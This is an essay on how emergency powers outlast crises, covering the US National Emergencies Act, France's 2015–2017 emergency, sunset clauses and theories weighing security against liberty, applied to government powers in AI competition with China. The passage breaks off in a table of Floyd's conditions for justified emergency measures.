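After a crisis, governments often give up only some of the powers they gained during it. Scholars call this the ratchet effect. A government that acquired new powers over AI to compete with China might likewise keep them after the competition faded, and it may never be clear that the competition is over.

### How the ratchet works

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave the standard account in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government grows slowly in normal times, but when a war or a depression strikes, the public demands action and the government quickly takes on new tasks and powers. When the crisis passes, it gives up only some of them. Government is then larger than slow growth would have made it, and the next crisis starts from that level.

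Suppose a government runs 10 programmes when a war begins, adds 20 and closes 15 of them afterwards. It is left with 15, whereas peacetime growth might have brought it to 11 or 12.

The F. A. Hayek Program at George Mason University summarises Higgs's explanation of why emergency powers persist. New agencies have staff and budgets to defend. A measure that people accepted once becomes a precedent, and people who live with a power for years stop finding it strange. Higgs thought that whether a crisis expands government also depends on beliefs about government's proper role. The federal government did little in the depression of the 1890s because most of its leaders thought relief was not its job, whereas leaders in the 1930s thought it was.

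Politicians also take a personal risk when they give up a power. If an attack follows, opponents will blame them, even if the power would not have prevented it. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency in France after terrorist attacks in November 2015. On 14 July 2016 he said that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within hours Hollande announced that he would extend the emergency.

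Spending figures only partly support Higgs's ratchet. US federal spending was about 10% of the economy in 1940, passed 40% during the Second World War and fell back to about 11% by 1948. It rose to about 20% in the Korean War and then stayed well above its 1948 level, but the Cold War continued, so a lasting threat may explain this equally well. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest governments relative to its economy.

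In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs argues that economists miss changes in a government's scope and power because these leave no convenient data series. The rule that made atomic research secret from the moment it was created supports his point, since it cost almost nothing and would barely show up in spending figures. But a claim about things nobody has measured is hard to refute, and a historian who looks for measures left over from past crises will always find some. Some may also deserve to stay, because the danger persists or the measure proved useful.

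### States of emergency and democratic decline

Cross-country studies address a narrower question, whether democracies weaken while an emergency is in force. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) found that, among 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, erosion was 59% more likely under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020; published in a journal in 2021), puts the figure at 75%. The difference suggests that the estimated effect depends a good deal on choices in the analysis.

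Both figures are relative. If a democracy had a 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%, and most years under an emergency would still pass without a decline.

Researchers also struggle to tell how much of the decline emergencies cause. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts or jail opponents has a good reason to declare an emergency. Turkey's government was imprisoning journalists before the failed coup of July 2016, after which it declared an emergency that lasted two years. Some of Turkey's later decline would probably have happened anyway. Researchers can control for a country's wealth or recent conflicts, but they cannot observe what its leader intends. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this problem when they compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse.

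They applied their findings to the United States after Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in 2019. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they wrote that he had put the country in "bad company", although its democracy was much more robust than Turkey's.

Governments can also do similar damage without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government in India combined formal emergency powers with a stream of presidential orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declarations would miss much of this. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in a Chicago law journal, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy and tentatively concludes that the growth of the security apparatus and the rise of populist politics matter more than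 emergency powers. If so, stricter rules on declarations would not solve most of the problem.

About nine in ten national constitutions now contain rules on who may declare an emergency and what powers it brings. In *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared deaths from natural disasters, controlling for each disaster's severity. More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, and the harm was larger where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

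Governments don't choose when earthquakes strike, so this approach avoids part of the difficulty with Lührmann and Rooney's data. Another part remains because countries choose their constitutions, and those that prefer a powerful executive may also have weaker building standards or slower rescue services, which would raise the death toll regardless of the constitution.

*Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) codes the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012, so researchers can compare many more designs. But formal rules can be misleading, as they are in the United States.

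### Forty-seven open emergencies

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly because old emergencies never seemed to end. The one Harry Truman declared in 1950 over the Korean War was still in effect. But under the act, a president can renew an emergency every year by issuing a short notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026.

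| Status in June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Clearly still in effect | 47 |
| Ended by a president | 32 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Lapsed because no president renewed it | 1 |
| Unclear, or never formally renewed or ended | 10 |

The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every later president has renewed the emergency, as Little (2025) recounts for the History Channel's website. Some of the 32 emergencies that presidents ended continued under new declarations. In 1994, Bill Clinton revoked an emergency over chemical and biological weapons in the same order that declared a wider one over weapons of mass destruction, which is still in force.

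Several emergencies have outlived much of their original purpose. Barack Obama ended the protections for Iraqi oil money in 2014 but left the underlying emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. The emergency that George W. Bush declared in 2001 to keep export controls running also remains in force, although Congress gave those controls a permanent basis in 2018. In 2015 Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela, a step that legally required an "unusual and extraordinary threat". A senior member of his staff then admitted that the administration did not consider the country a danger to American security, according to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*.

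The total is less alarming than it sounds, because most open emergencies let the government freeze the assets of foreign officials, traffickers or armed groups, and few Americans notice them. Presidents renew them partly because these sanctions normally depend on an open emergency. Ending one could return money to its targets, even if nobody thinks the situation is still urgent.

But Trump has also used emergencies for domestic policy. In January 2026 he renewed his energy emergency, which is based on a shortage of supply, without giving further reasons. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, points out that the administration was obstructing wind power at the same time, and that this contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new capacity. Diamond works for an environmental law centre that disagrees with Trump's energy policy, but obstructing new supply does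 contradict the stated reason for the emergency.

Emergency declarations have also become more frequent. The Brennan Center lists 11 new declarations by Trump between January 2025 and January 2026. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* counts the same number for Joe Biden's whole presidency. In August 2025, Trump also renewed Biden's emergency on investment in Chinese AI.

### How Congress lost its simple majority

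Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement. It could do so by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. The act required a vote after three days of debate, so a minority of senators could not filibuster the resolution, as Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) explains.

Congress could once end a national emergency by a vote the president could not veto. It lost this power because of an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Officials had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, but the House of Representatives overruled them under a law that let either chamber do so. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and giving the president a chance to veto it. Hundreds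 of laws contained similar provisions, including the National Emergencies Act, which Congress amended in 1985 to require a joint resolution that the president can veto.

A president who wants to keep an emergency therefore needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Biden ended that emergency in 2021, and Trump declared a new one on the day he returned to office.

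Congress has ended just one emergency, over COVID-19, in April 2023. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it, having already planned to end the emergency a month later. *Chadha* doesn't fully explain this record, because Congress hardly used the power that the ruling took away. The 1976 act requires each chamber to consider every open emergency at least once every six months, but neither did so for more than forty years.

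### How France made its emergency permanent

France shows that an emergency can end on schedule while many of its powers continue. President Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks by gunmen and suicide bombers that killed 130 people in and around Paris. He used a 1955 law, passed during the Algerian War, that allows an emergency to last 12 days before Parliament must extend it. Parliament extended this one six times, and it lasted almost two years.

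The law let local representatives of the government order searches without a judge's approval, and let the interior minister confine people to their homes. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. The first few thousand found weapons and drugs but led to only a handful of terrorism investigations. Officials also put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference, arguing that the police were too busy with terrorism to handle violent protests.

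Emmanuel Macron promised to end the emergency, and it expired on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier he had signed a counterterrorism act that put milder versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could confine a suspect to a town instead of a home. They could still search homes to prevent terrorism, but only if a judge agreed first. They could also close places of worship that encouraged terrorism and set up security zones around events.

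These were real improvements, especially the judge's role in searches. But the emergency powers had needed a new vote every few months, whereas the new ones were due to last until the end of 2020. Parliament then extended them for seven months, and in July 2021 it made them permanent. By then, few French politicians were asking whether the country should have such powers, and the debate was about how to adjust them, which is roughly what Higgs would predict.

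### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed the other two, one of which was the basis for collecting telephone records, before they lapsed in 2020.

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. It renewed or replaced the act for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent terrorism law in 2000. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended on schedule two years later, and ministers dropped others early. Vaccines had visibly reduced the danger, and voters were tired of restrictions.

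Expiry dates seem to work best when people can see that the danger has faded. Even when legislators renew a power, the deadline can make officials explain how they have used it and give critics a chance to win changes. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the approaching expiry of the telephone-records provision helped push Congress to end bulk collection in 2015.

It also matters who can renew emergency powers. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency expires after one year unless the president, who has an interest in keeping the powers, extends it. The Cato Institute proposes that new emergencies expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress vote again every year. In late 2022, members of both parties backed bills with a 30-day limit, according to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*. Supporters of reform included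 Bernie Sanders, who four years later called AI a national emergency in the Senate.

Under these proposals, a president would need a majority in Congress to support an emergency, instead of a third of one chamber to oppose ending it. Dayton, who testified for the Niskanen Center at a House hearing on "never ending emergencies", saw a growing consensus for this approach. Presidents have little reason to sign such a law, and Diamond expects Trump would veto it.

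### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. The emergency would get harder to prolong as the shock wore off, and the opposition could block further extensions.

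The votes in France's National Assembly give some idea of how this might work, although several French extensions lasted longer than Ackerman would allow.

| Vote | For | Against | Share in favour | Share Ackerman would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551 | 6 | 98.9% | Majority |
| February 2016 | 212 | 31 | 87.2% | 60% |
| May 2016 | 46 | 20 | 69.7% | 70% |
| July 2016 | 489 | 26 | 95.0% | 80% |
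| December 2016 | 288 | 32 | 90.0% | 80% |
| July 2017 | 137 | 13 | 91.3% | 80% |

Ackerman's rule would probably not have ended the French emergency early. Only the May 2016 vote would have failed under it, and one more supporter would have been enough to pass it. Most of the 577 deputies did not take part in that vote, so the government would surely have found another supporter if the rule had required it. Support rose again after the attack in Nice.

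Ackerman's rule could matter more in the United States, where a president can rarely count on 60% of either chamber without votes from the other party. But a fifth of the legislature could end a measure the country still needed, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes. Ackerman designed the rule for the aftermath of a terrorist attack, and it would be less suited to a rivalry that lasts decades.

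### Independent reviewers and judges

Legislators can judge a power better if somebody with access to secret files tells them how officials have used it. Britain has an independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, usually a senior barrister, who sees classified material and publishes regular reports. The reviewer can't cancel a power, but ministers have to answer the criticism. A reviewer is a weak check on a president who can remove them. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did similar work on telephone records, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed three of its members, leaving it without the quorum it needs for much of its work.

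Judges are harder to remove, but American courts often refuse to decide whether a declared emergency is real. Diamond wants them to take a "harder look" when a government shows a pattern of bad faith. They could hold evidentiary hearings and order officials to hand over documents, which they rarely do when reviewing an agency's decisions. Such scrutiny might have exposed the inconsistency between the declared energy emergency and the government's treatment of wind power. It would help less when the evidence is secret and officials sincerely believe in the danger.

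### A rivalry with no armistice

Some emergencies have an obvious end. In September 2005, President Bush suspended federal wage rules in the area hit by Hurricane Katrina, and he restored them eight weeks later. Wars usually end with a surrender or a treaty. Competition over AI may continue without any event that makes it clear to officials or voters that emergency powers should end.

The emergency that Bush declared three days after the September 11 attacks is a closer parallel. Biden renewed it in September 2024 on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues" (notice reproduced by Counsel Stack). That was true, but it would be true in almost any year, and a president could use the same reason to renew an emergency over China indefinitely.

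Officials could use both good and bad news about AI to justify renewing the controls. They can say that the controls are working and must stay to protect the lead if American companies are ahead, or that the danger has grown if Chinese companies catch up. Some controls may also expand without a new decision. The limits on investment in Chinese AI cover any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and more ordinary models will exceed that amount as computing gets cheaper.

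Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that concern about catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Waiting for a disaster is risky if it might be irreversible. But it is even harder for officials to know when to stop if they are acting on a forecast, because the forecast can remain alarming for years without anything happening.

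Lawmakers want a kill switch for dangerous AI systems, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that nobody has settled who would use it, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises similar doubts about three proposals that California and members of Congress put forward in November 2026, none of which had become law.

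Legislators could answer those questions in advance by naming the official who decides, defining the systems covered and publishing the evidence that would trigger a shutdown. They could also make each order expire within days unless a court or legislature extended it. A short deadline suits shutdowns because each one responds to a particular incident, and engineers can check whether they have fixed the fault.

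Controls aimed at China have no clear end point, so they need an expiry date. Congress could make them expire every two or three years unless renewed, and require officials to say beforehand what evidence would lead them to relax each one. Its new law on investment in Chinese technology instead removes even the president's yearly decision on whether to continue the restrictions.

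## The argument that the level of threat sets the limit

Expiry dates and legislative votes limit how long a government can keep an emergency power. They don't settle what it may do with the power in the meantime. Many people would say that this depends on the danger, since a government may surely do more against an invasion than against a smuggling ring. The threat-level argument makes a rule of that intuition:

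1. A government must protect its people, and most of their liberties depend on its survival.
2. A measure is acceptable if its expected good exceeds its expected harm.
3. The graver the threat, the more good a protective measure does.
4. So the graver the threat, the more harm a government may do to meet it.
5. So the threat alone sets the limit, and no measure is off the table in advance.

Much of this argument is common sense. A firefighter may break down a door to reach a burning kitchen but not to test a smoke alarm. But a graver threat doesn't necessarily make a particular measure more useful, and some acts may be wrong however much good they would do.

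### The case for a sliding scale

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule give the fullest defence of this argument. They argue that a government should be free to use any legal instrument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. They picture the trade-off between security and liberty as a curve, which they call a frontier. A wasteful government is inside the curve and can have more of both, for example by replacing a slow airport search with a scanner that is quicker and finds more weapons. Once it has made all such improvements, it can get more security only by giving up some liberty.

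An emergency changes how much security and liberty are each worth. Posner and Vermeule explain, in a passage reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), that a well-run government tightens security while the gain is worth more than the lost liberty, and relaxes it when the reverse is true. In their earlier article *Accommodating emergencies*, they apply this to rights, arguing that violations that are intolerable in normal times "become tolerable when the stakes are higher".

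They want judges to uphold any emergency measure that has a rational basis, which in practice means nearly all of them. They argue that officials do no worse in an emergency than at other times, though not that governments always handle emergencies well. Since judges know less about the danger, they see no reason to expect judges to choose better policies. They also deny that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. The repeal of America's wartime Sedition Act fits that view, but the dozens of national emergencies that presidents keep renewing do not. Vermeule (2016), in *Trading liberty for security*, thought the United States had adapted well after September 11, giving up some liberty "for greater gains in security".

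This theory still limits emergency measures. Blackman (2011), in *The Social Cost Frontier*, points out that anyone who accepts the curve has to reject both "liberty is priceless" and "security at all costs". A measure is unjustified, even in a grave emergency, if it destroys more liberty than the security it provides is worth.

Much therefore depends on who weighs security against liberty. Posner and Vermeule define a rational and well-functioning government as one that makes no systematic errors, serves the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to restrict it. Few real governments would meet that standard. Sagar, in *Who Holds the Balance?*, adds that state secrecy lets officials manipulate the safeguards meant to keep the balance fair, so outsiders often discover mistakes only afterwards. Posner and Vermeule could rightly answer that secrecy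 also handicaps judges, but this supports deference only if officials deserve trust.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer allowed much less in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought that armies must never deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and extreme, and by extreme he meant something like the enslavement or extermination of a people, not just a lost war.

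Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. When British leaders chose that policy in late 1940, Nazi Germany dominated Europe, no other great power was fighting it, and bombers were almost the only means of striking back. Walzer thought the policy might have been defensible then, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and a German victory had become unlikely. Most of the civilians killed by the bombing died after that point.

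Even in the worst period, it was doubtful that bombing could avert defeat. A British review of aerial photographs in August 1941 found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking a target had come within five miles of it.

Walzer rejected the sliding scale, though he may look like an ally of Posner and Vermeule. He held that rights keep their full force as danger grows and give way only when catastrophe is imminent, and that a leader who overrides them even then is still guilty of a wrong. He also distrusted the words "emergency" and "crisis", which he called "cant words, used to prepare our minds for acts of brutality".

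Competition over AI might meet the condition of extreme danger if a rival could use the technology to impose a permanent tyranny. Imminence is much harder to show. Someone who expects a rival to gain a permanent lead could argue that a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is near, even if the disaster itself is not. This amendment is reasonable, but it makes imminence much easier to claim, because a forecaster can always place the last chance within the next few years.

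### Mild and strong versions in AI policy

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei applies a mild version of this argument to companies like his own. He proposes that governments regulate frontier models roughly as they regulate airliners, with compulsory testing and a power to block release. He writes that tougher rules might be necessary if the most capable systems came to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". For now, he wants governments to design rules for the dangers that are already emerging.

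In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argues that a biological attack could kill millions, and that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". The precautions he defends include filters that block answers about biological weapons. In some of Anthropic's models, these filters account for close to 5% of running costs. The threat-level argument is most convincing in cases like this, where the possible harm is enormous and the precaution is fairly cheap.

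Senator Bernie Sanders would take a precaution that requires far greater sacrifice, a ban on superintelligence. Neither he nor Amodei claims that a grave enough threat would justify every possible measure. But if we accept Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the survival of the free world is at stake, it's hard to think of a sacrifice that would be too great.

### What a greater threat changes

An illustrative calculation shows when a greater threat justifies stronger measures. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm and has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 20 units. A government proposes intrusive checks on AI researchers, which would do 2 units of harm and cut the chance to 19%, reducing the expected loss to 19 units. The checks would prevent 1 unit of expected harm but do 2 units of harm themselves, so they are not justified.

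Now suppose that the chance is 40% instead of 20%. If the checks still lower it by one percentage point, to 39%, the gain is still 1, which is less than their cost of 2. The result changes if the checks instead remove the same share of the risk in both cases. Checks that remove a twentieth of the risk cut a 20% chance to 19% and a 40% chance to 38%. In the second case the gain is 2, which equals the cost.

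| Chance of disaster before | What the checks remove | Chance after | Gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One point, a twentieth of the risk | 19% | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| 40% | One point | 39% | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| 40% | A twentieth of the risk | 38% | 2 | 2 | Breaks even |

The gain from a measure is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. A more likely disaster raises the gain only if the measure then reduces that probability by more. A worse disaster makes an effective measure more valuable. If the loss were 200, for example, cutting its probability by one percentage point would gain 2. But a measure with no effect gains nothing at any level of threat. If a measure provokes a rival into moving faster, it may increase the risk, in which case a larger loss strengthens the case against it.

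Some measures remove a fixed share of the risk. For example, if better protection of model weights stops one in twenty attempted thefts, it stops more thefts when there are more attempts. By contrast, the bulk collection of American telephone records achieved very little, even though the danger from terrorism was serious.

Posner and Vermeule could accept all of this, because they also weigh the gain from each extra measure against the harm it does. The argument is more awkward for officials and campaigners who describe a threat at length but hardly mention how much their proposal would reduce it.

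### When the loss has no limit

The calculation breaks down if someone treats the loss as infinite, which is tempting when the subject is human extinction or the permanent end of freedom. Any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss is infinitely valuable, so the threat no longer sets a limit. Every measure passes if it lowers that chance at all and does only finite harm. Creating a secret police force or closing every university mathematics department would pass if it lowered the chance of disaster by one in a trillion.

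If the stakes are infinite, a government also cannot choose between policies by comparing their expected value. One adviser could argue that a crash programme to build AGI before China does has a tiny chance of preventing permanent tyranny, and another that a ban on AGI has a tiny chance of preventing extinction. Both policies would then have infinite expected value, and a government cannot adopt both. If each policy also slightly raises the risk of the disaster that the other would prevent, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

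A defender of the argument can instead treat the loss as very large but finite. This restores a limit in principle, but the result then depends on guesses about tiny changes in probability. If the loss is a million units, lowering the chance of disaster by one in 100,000 is worth 10 units, which easily justifies a measure that does 2 units of harm. Nobody can measure such a small effect, so whoever supplies the estimate effectively decides whether the measure is justified.

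*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009), a critique of American counterterrorism policy, describes a real case of this error. In Holmes's account, Vice President Dick Cheney and others multiplied a horrifying harm by a tiny probability and concluded that they had to act at once, without first asking which other catastrophes were equally likely. Holmes writes that a 1% chance that Saddam Hussein would give al-Qaeda a weapon of mass destruction could not justify putting 70% of the country's security resources into Iraq. Sending most of the CIA's Arabic speakers there, for example, took them away from other missions. Likewise, a government that assigned nearly all its AI specialists to outpacing China would have few left to guard against engineered pathogens.

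### Who gains security and who loses liberty

A single figure for the harm a measure does also leaves out who is harmed. In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complains that people who discuss the trade-off define liberty carefully but almost never say what they mean by security. If security means the safety of as many people as possible, a government can increase it by making a minority much less safe, as the US Army did when it interned Japanese Americans.

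Suppose a security programme produces 3 units of benefit, spread thinly over a whole country, and 2 units of harm, all of it to Chinese-born researchers who lose their jobs. The programme passes a test that compares total benefit with total harm, but that test can't show whether the programme is fair.

Holmes asks "Whose liberty? Whose security?" about American policy after 2001. He argues that most Americans gave up very little compared with foreign prisoners and the hundreds of thousands of Iraqi civilians who suffered for small or imaginary gains in American safety. He also notes that defenders of wide presidential power wanted to restrict the rights of terrorism suspects but rarely mentioned the right to bear arms or the freedom to sell missiles and bomb components abroad. Accepting AI surveillance of the public for the sake of security, but no restriction on chip sales, is similarly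 selective.

Waldron thinks even the people a measure protects may lose something, because if the state sacrifices another person's safety for theirs, they can't be certain it won't one day do the reverse. He admits that a white American might feel fairly sure after September 11 that it won't. But that confidence would now depend on being white, or on not looking Arab, and no longer simply on being American.

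Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, reply that in an emergency, democracies are no more likely than usual to fail minorities, and courts are less able to help. They also argue that a selfish majority could just as easily choose too much liberty as too much security. That is possible in theory, but the internment and the dismissal of gay federal employees are examples of too much security. Even if governments neglect minorities equally at all times, they can do more damage with emergency powers.

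Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, regards the trade-off between liberty and security as consistent with critics' claims that liberty is part of security and that many policies could improve both. Waldron partly agrees. He warns against "wordgames" that would define the conflict away, since a person may still have to choose between being sure of their liberty and being sure of their safety.

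### Why rules can help in a crisis

Holmes uses an episode from a hospital to answer a common argument for giving officials a free hand, that rules constrain them when the danger is greatest. His daughter was in a coma after a fall, and two nurses hurried in to prepare a transfusion. One read out the blood type on the bag while the other read it from her chart. Then they swapped and did it again. They took the time to do this even though the transfusion was urgent, because they knew that people under pressure make fatal mistakes.

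The usual reply is that nurses see the same problems every week, whereas a new kind of enemy makes old rules useless. Holmes concedes that some rules should be dropped, but he thinks people who argue this way confuse new threats with urgent ones. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters follow a drill. Nuclear terrorism was new, but the danger would last for decades, so officials had time to consult. For threats like that, he recommends rules about how to decide, similar to getting a second opinion before major surgery.

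A grave threat is a poor reason to improvise, whether or not a decision is urgent. Most decisions about AI rivalry are new but not urgent. An official drafting export controls or a surveillance programme usually has weeks or months. If a model were attacking hospital networks, engineers would have no time to debate and would need a shutdown drill they had already practised.

Holmes also values rules because they make people look for dangers they would otherwise miss. American intelligence agencies reportedly hesitated to hire native Arabic speakers with relatives in Muslim countries, whose backgrounds were hard to check. That lowered the risk of employing a spy but made the agencies worse at understanding their enemy. An AI company that stopped hiring Chinese-born researchers would face the same trade-off between two kinds of security, rather than one between security and liberty.

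Posner and Vermeule warn that too much procedure can be disastrous when time is short, and they doubt that judges know enough to improve decisions. But officials who can see the secret evidence and have no stake in the measure could give a second opinion instead. Such reviewers might have raised milder options in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Fear is a poor measure of danger

When there is little evidence about a threat, officials may judge it by how frightened people are. Waldron imagines Americans in 2006 fearing terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel, where attacks were much more frequent. Israeli-style security might calm them, but it would be out of proportion to the danger they faced. He then asks what a government should do if only locking up all young Muslim men would calm them.

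Waldron accepts that fear is a harm in itself and that people need some confidence in the future to make plans. Reducing fear is therefore a legitimate aim, and a government can often pursue it by publishing accurate information. But the strength of people's fear doesn't show how likely an attack is, so it can't be used as the probability of disaster in a calculation like the one above.

Posner and Vermeule defend fear up to a point, because it can push a slow government to act. They also doubt that any institution, including the courts, can keep its decision-makers free of panic without unacceptable drawbacks. American alarm over Sputnik, for example, led Congress to spend more on science education, but it also helped convince the country of a missile gap that did not exist.

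Holmes describes the related mistake of assuming that a measure works because it hurts. When leaders have no good way to measure progress, he argues, protests from civil-liberties groups may persuade voters that the government is being tough. Hiring more translators would improve security without restricting anyone, but it causes no outcry, so few voters hear of it. Hiring more government engineers who can test AI models may also win leaders little credit.

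### Limits that do not move

People who believe in fixed limits accept that governments may do more in a grave emergency, but they think some measures remain forbidden. European human-rights law reflects this view, since governments can never suspend the ban on torture, even in an emergency.

One defence of such a limit is that torture is wrong whatever it achieves. The other is that officials under pressure are likely to see exceptions far more often than real ones occur, so they should be forbidden to decide case by case. Holmes compares the second kind of rule to hand-washing in hospitals, which nobody may skip by arguing that today is different.

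If a forbidden act really were the only way to prevent a massacre, people would die because the government kept to a fixed limit. Walzer made his exception for cases like that. But the exception depends on leaders to apply it properly, and Britain went on bombing German cities long after the emergency that might have excused it.

### Amodei's limits for democracies

Amodei proposes fixed limits on how democracies use AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that they should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Within those limits, he wants to arm democracies with AI, deny China advanced chips, and help intelligence services weaken autocracies from the inside. But he calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate".

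He doesn't think existing American law is enough to prevent them. He writes that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the Constitution. Nobody could have sorted through that many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and build a picture of which citizens were loyal. He would support a new civil-liberties law or even a constitutional amendment.

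He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears that a few people could operate a drone army without needing others to obey them. In his later essay, he proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the country and suggests that a court or legal panel might control an off switch for the rest.

Taken literally, the test of resemblance is too vague. Autocracies have spies and fighter aircraft, and few people think democracies should give theirs up. The test works better if it forbids uses that would help leaders escape the control of voters and courts. Amodei seems to mean this, since he says the limits are meant to stop governments from seizing power or repressing their own people.

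Amodei's two absolute bans protect only people at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that he considers the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries. It adds that Anthropic supplies Claude through Palantir, which helps the American immigration agency track down migrants. This doesn't clearly cross Amodei's lines, but the article argues that his products could still strengthen autocracy at home. Amodei sees some of this danger himself, comparing armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

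### If losing would end the same liberties

An obvious reply to Amodei is that a democracy defeated by an autocratic rival might keep none of the liberties he wants to protect. He himself fears a global dictatorship. If preventing one required mass surveillance, a country that refused to adopt it might keep its privacy for a few years and then lose it permanently.

This argument is a version of an older claim that rights are worth nothing without security. Waldron (2009) examines that claim in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*. In *Safety and security*, he argues that even if the claim is true, security doesn't deserve absolute priority. If security matters because it protects rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and leave nothing for the rights.

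The reply to Amodei works only if the forbidden practice would make defeat noticeably less likely, however terrible defeat would be. That is hard to believe of domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Amodei thinks chips are the main bottleneck in building powerful AI, and mass surveillance wouldn't give a government more of them. Surveillance might catch a spy trying to steal model weights, but it would be far less intrusive to watch only the people with access to the weights.

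Mass surveillance also raises the risk of autocracy at home. Suppose, again for illustration, that it cuts the chance of foreign domination from 20% to 19% but raises the chance of a home-grown autocracy from 1% to 3%. If either outcome counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss rises from 21 to 22. Placing a higher value on liberty makes the surveillance look even worse, because both outcomes would destroy liberty.

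If the surveillance instead cut the chance of foreign domination to 10%, the expected loss would fall to 13, and someone who cared only about the total would have to accept the surveillance. Someone who believed in fixed limits would still refuse. The best practical reason for refusing is that the officials who estimated those figures would probably be the ones who wanted to run the system.

Limits may also bring some strategic benefit. Amodei's later essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and defend one another, on the condition that members reject AI-powered repression. Countries might be more willing to join if they trusted the leading members not to use AI against ordinary people.

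The reply is much stronger for autonomous weapons, because a country that refused to build them could lose a war to one that did. Amodei does not rule them out, for that reason. His absolute bans apply where a democracy would lose little military strength by obeying them, and he asks for caution instead where it might lose a lot. That may be good judgement, but it leaves out the hardest case, a practice that is both repressive and decisive in war. If a system stopped AI-enabled sabotage by monitoring everyone, and so exposed every dissident, he would have to either drop his ban or accept a greater risk of losing.

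## Applying tests of a justified emergency to AI

Dario Amodei's limits forbid certain acts in advance. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, judges a whole emergency, from the decision to start it to the way it ends. Her just securitisation theory adapts the just war tradition, a set of centuries-old arguments about when and how states may fight. Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, which opens a 2022 debate about the theory, lists eleven conditions that apply to emergency measures but not to routine security policy.

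| Stage | Condition | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | A real danger is likely enough to destroy something or its essential character |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing in danger serves basic human needs; a state must also respect outsiders' needs |
| Starting | Right intention | The people raising the alarm sincerely want to protect it |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm |
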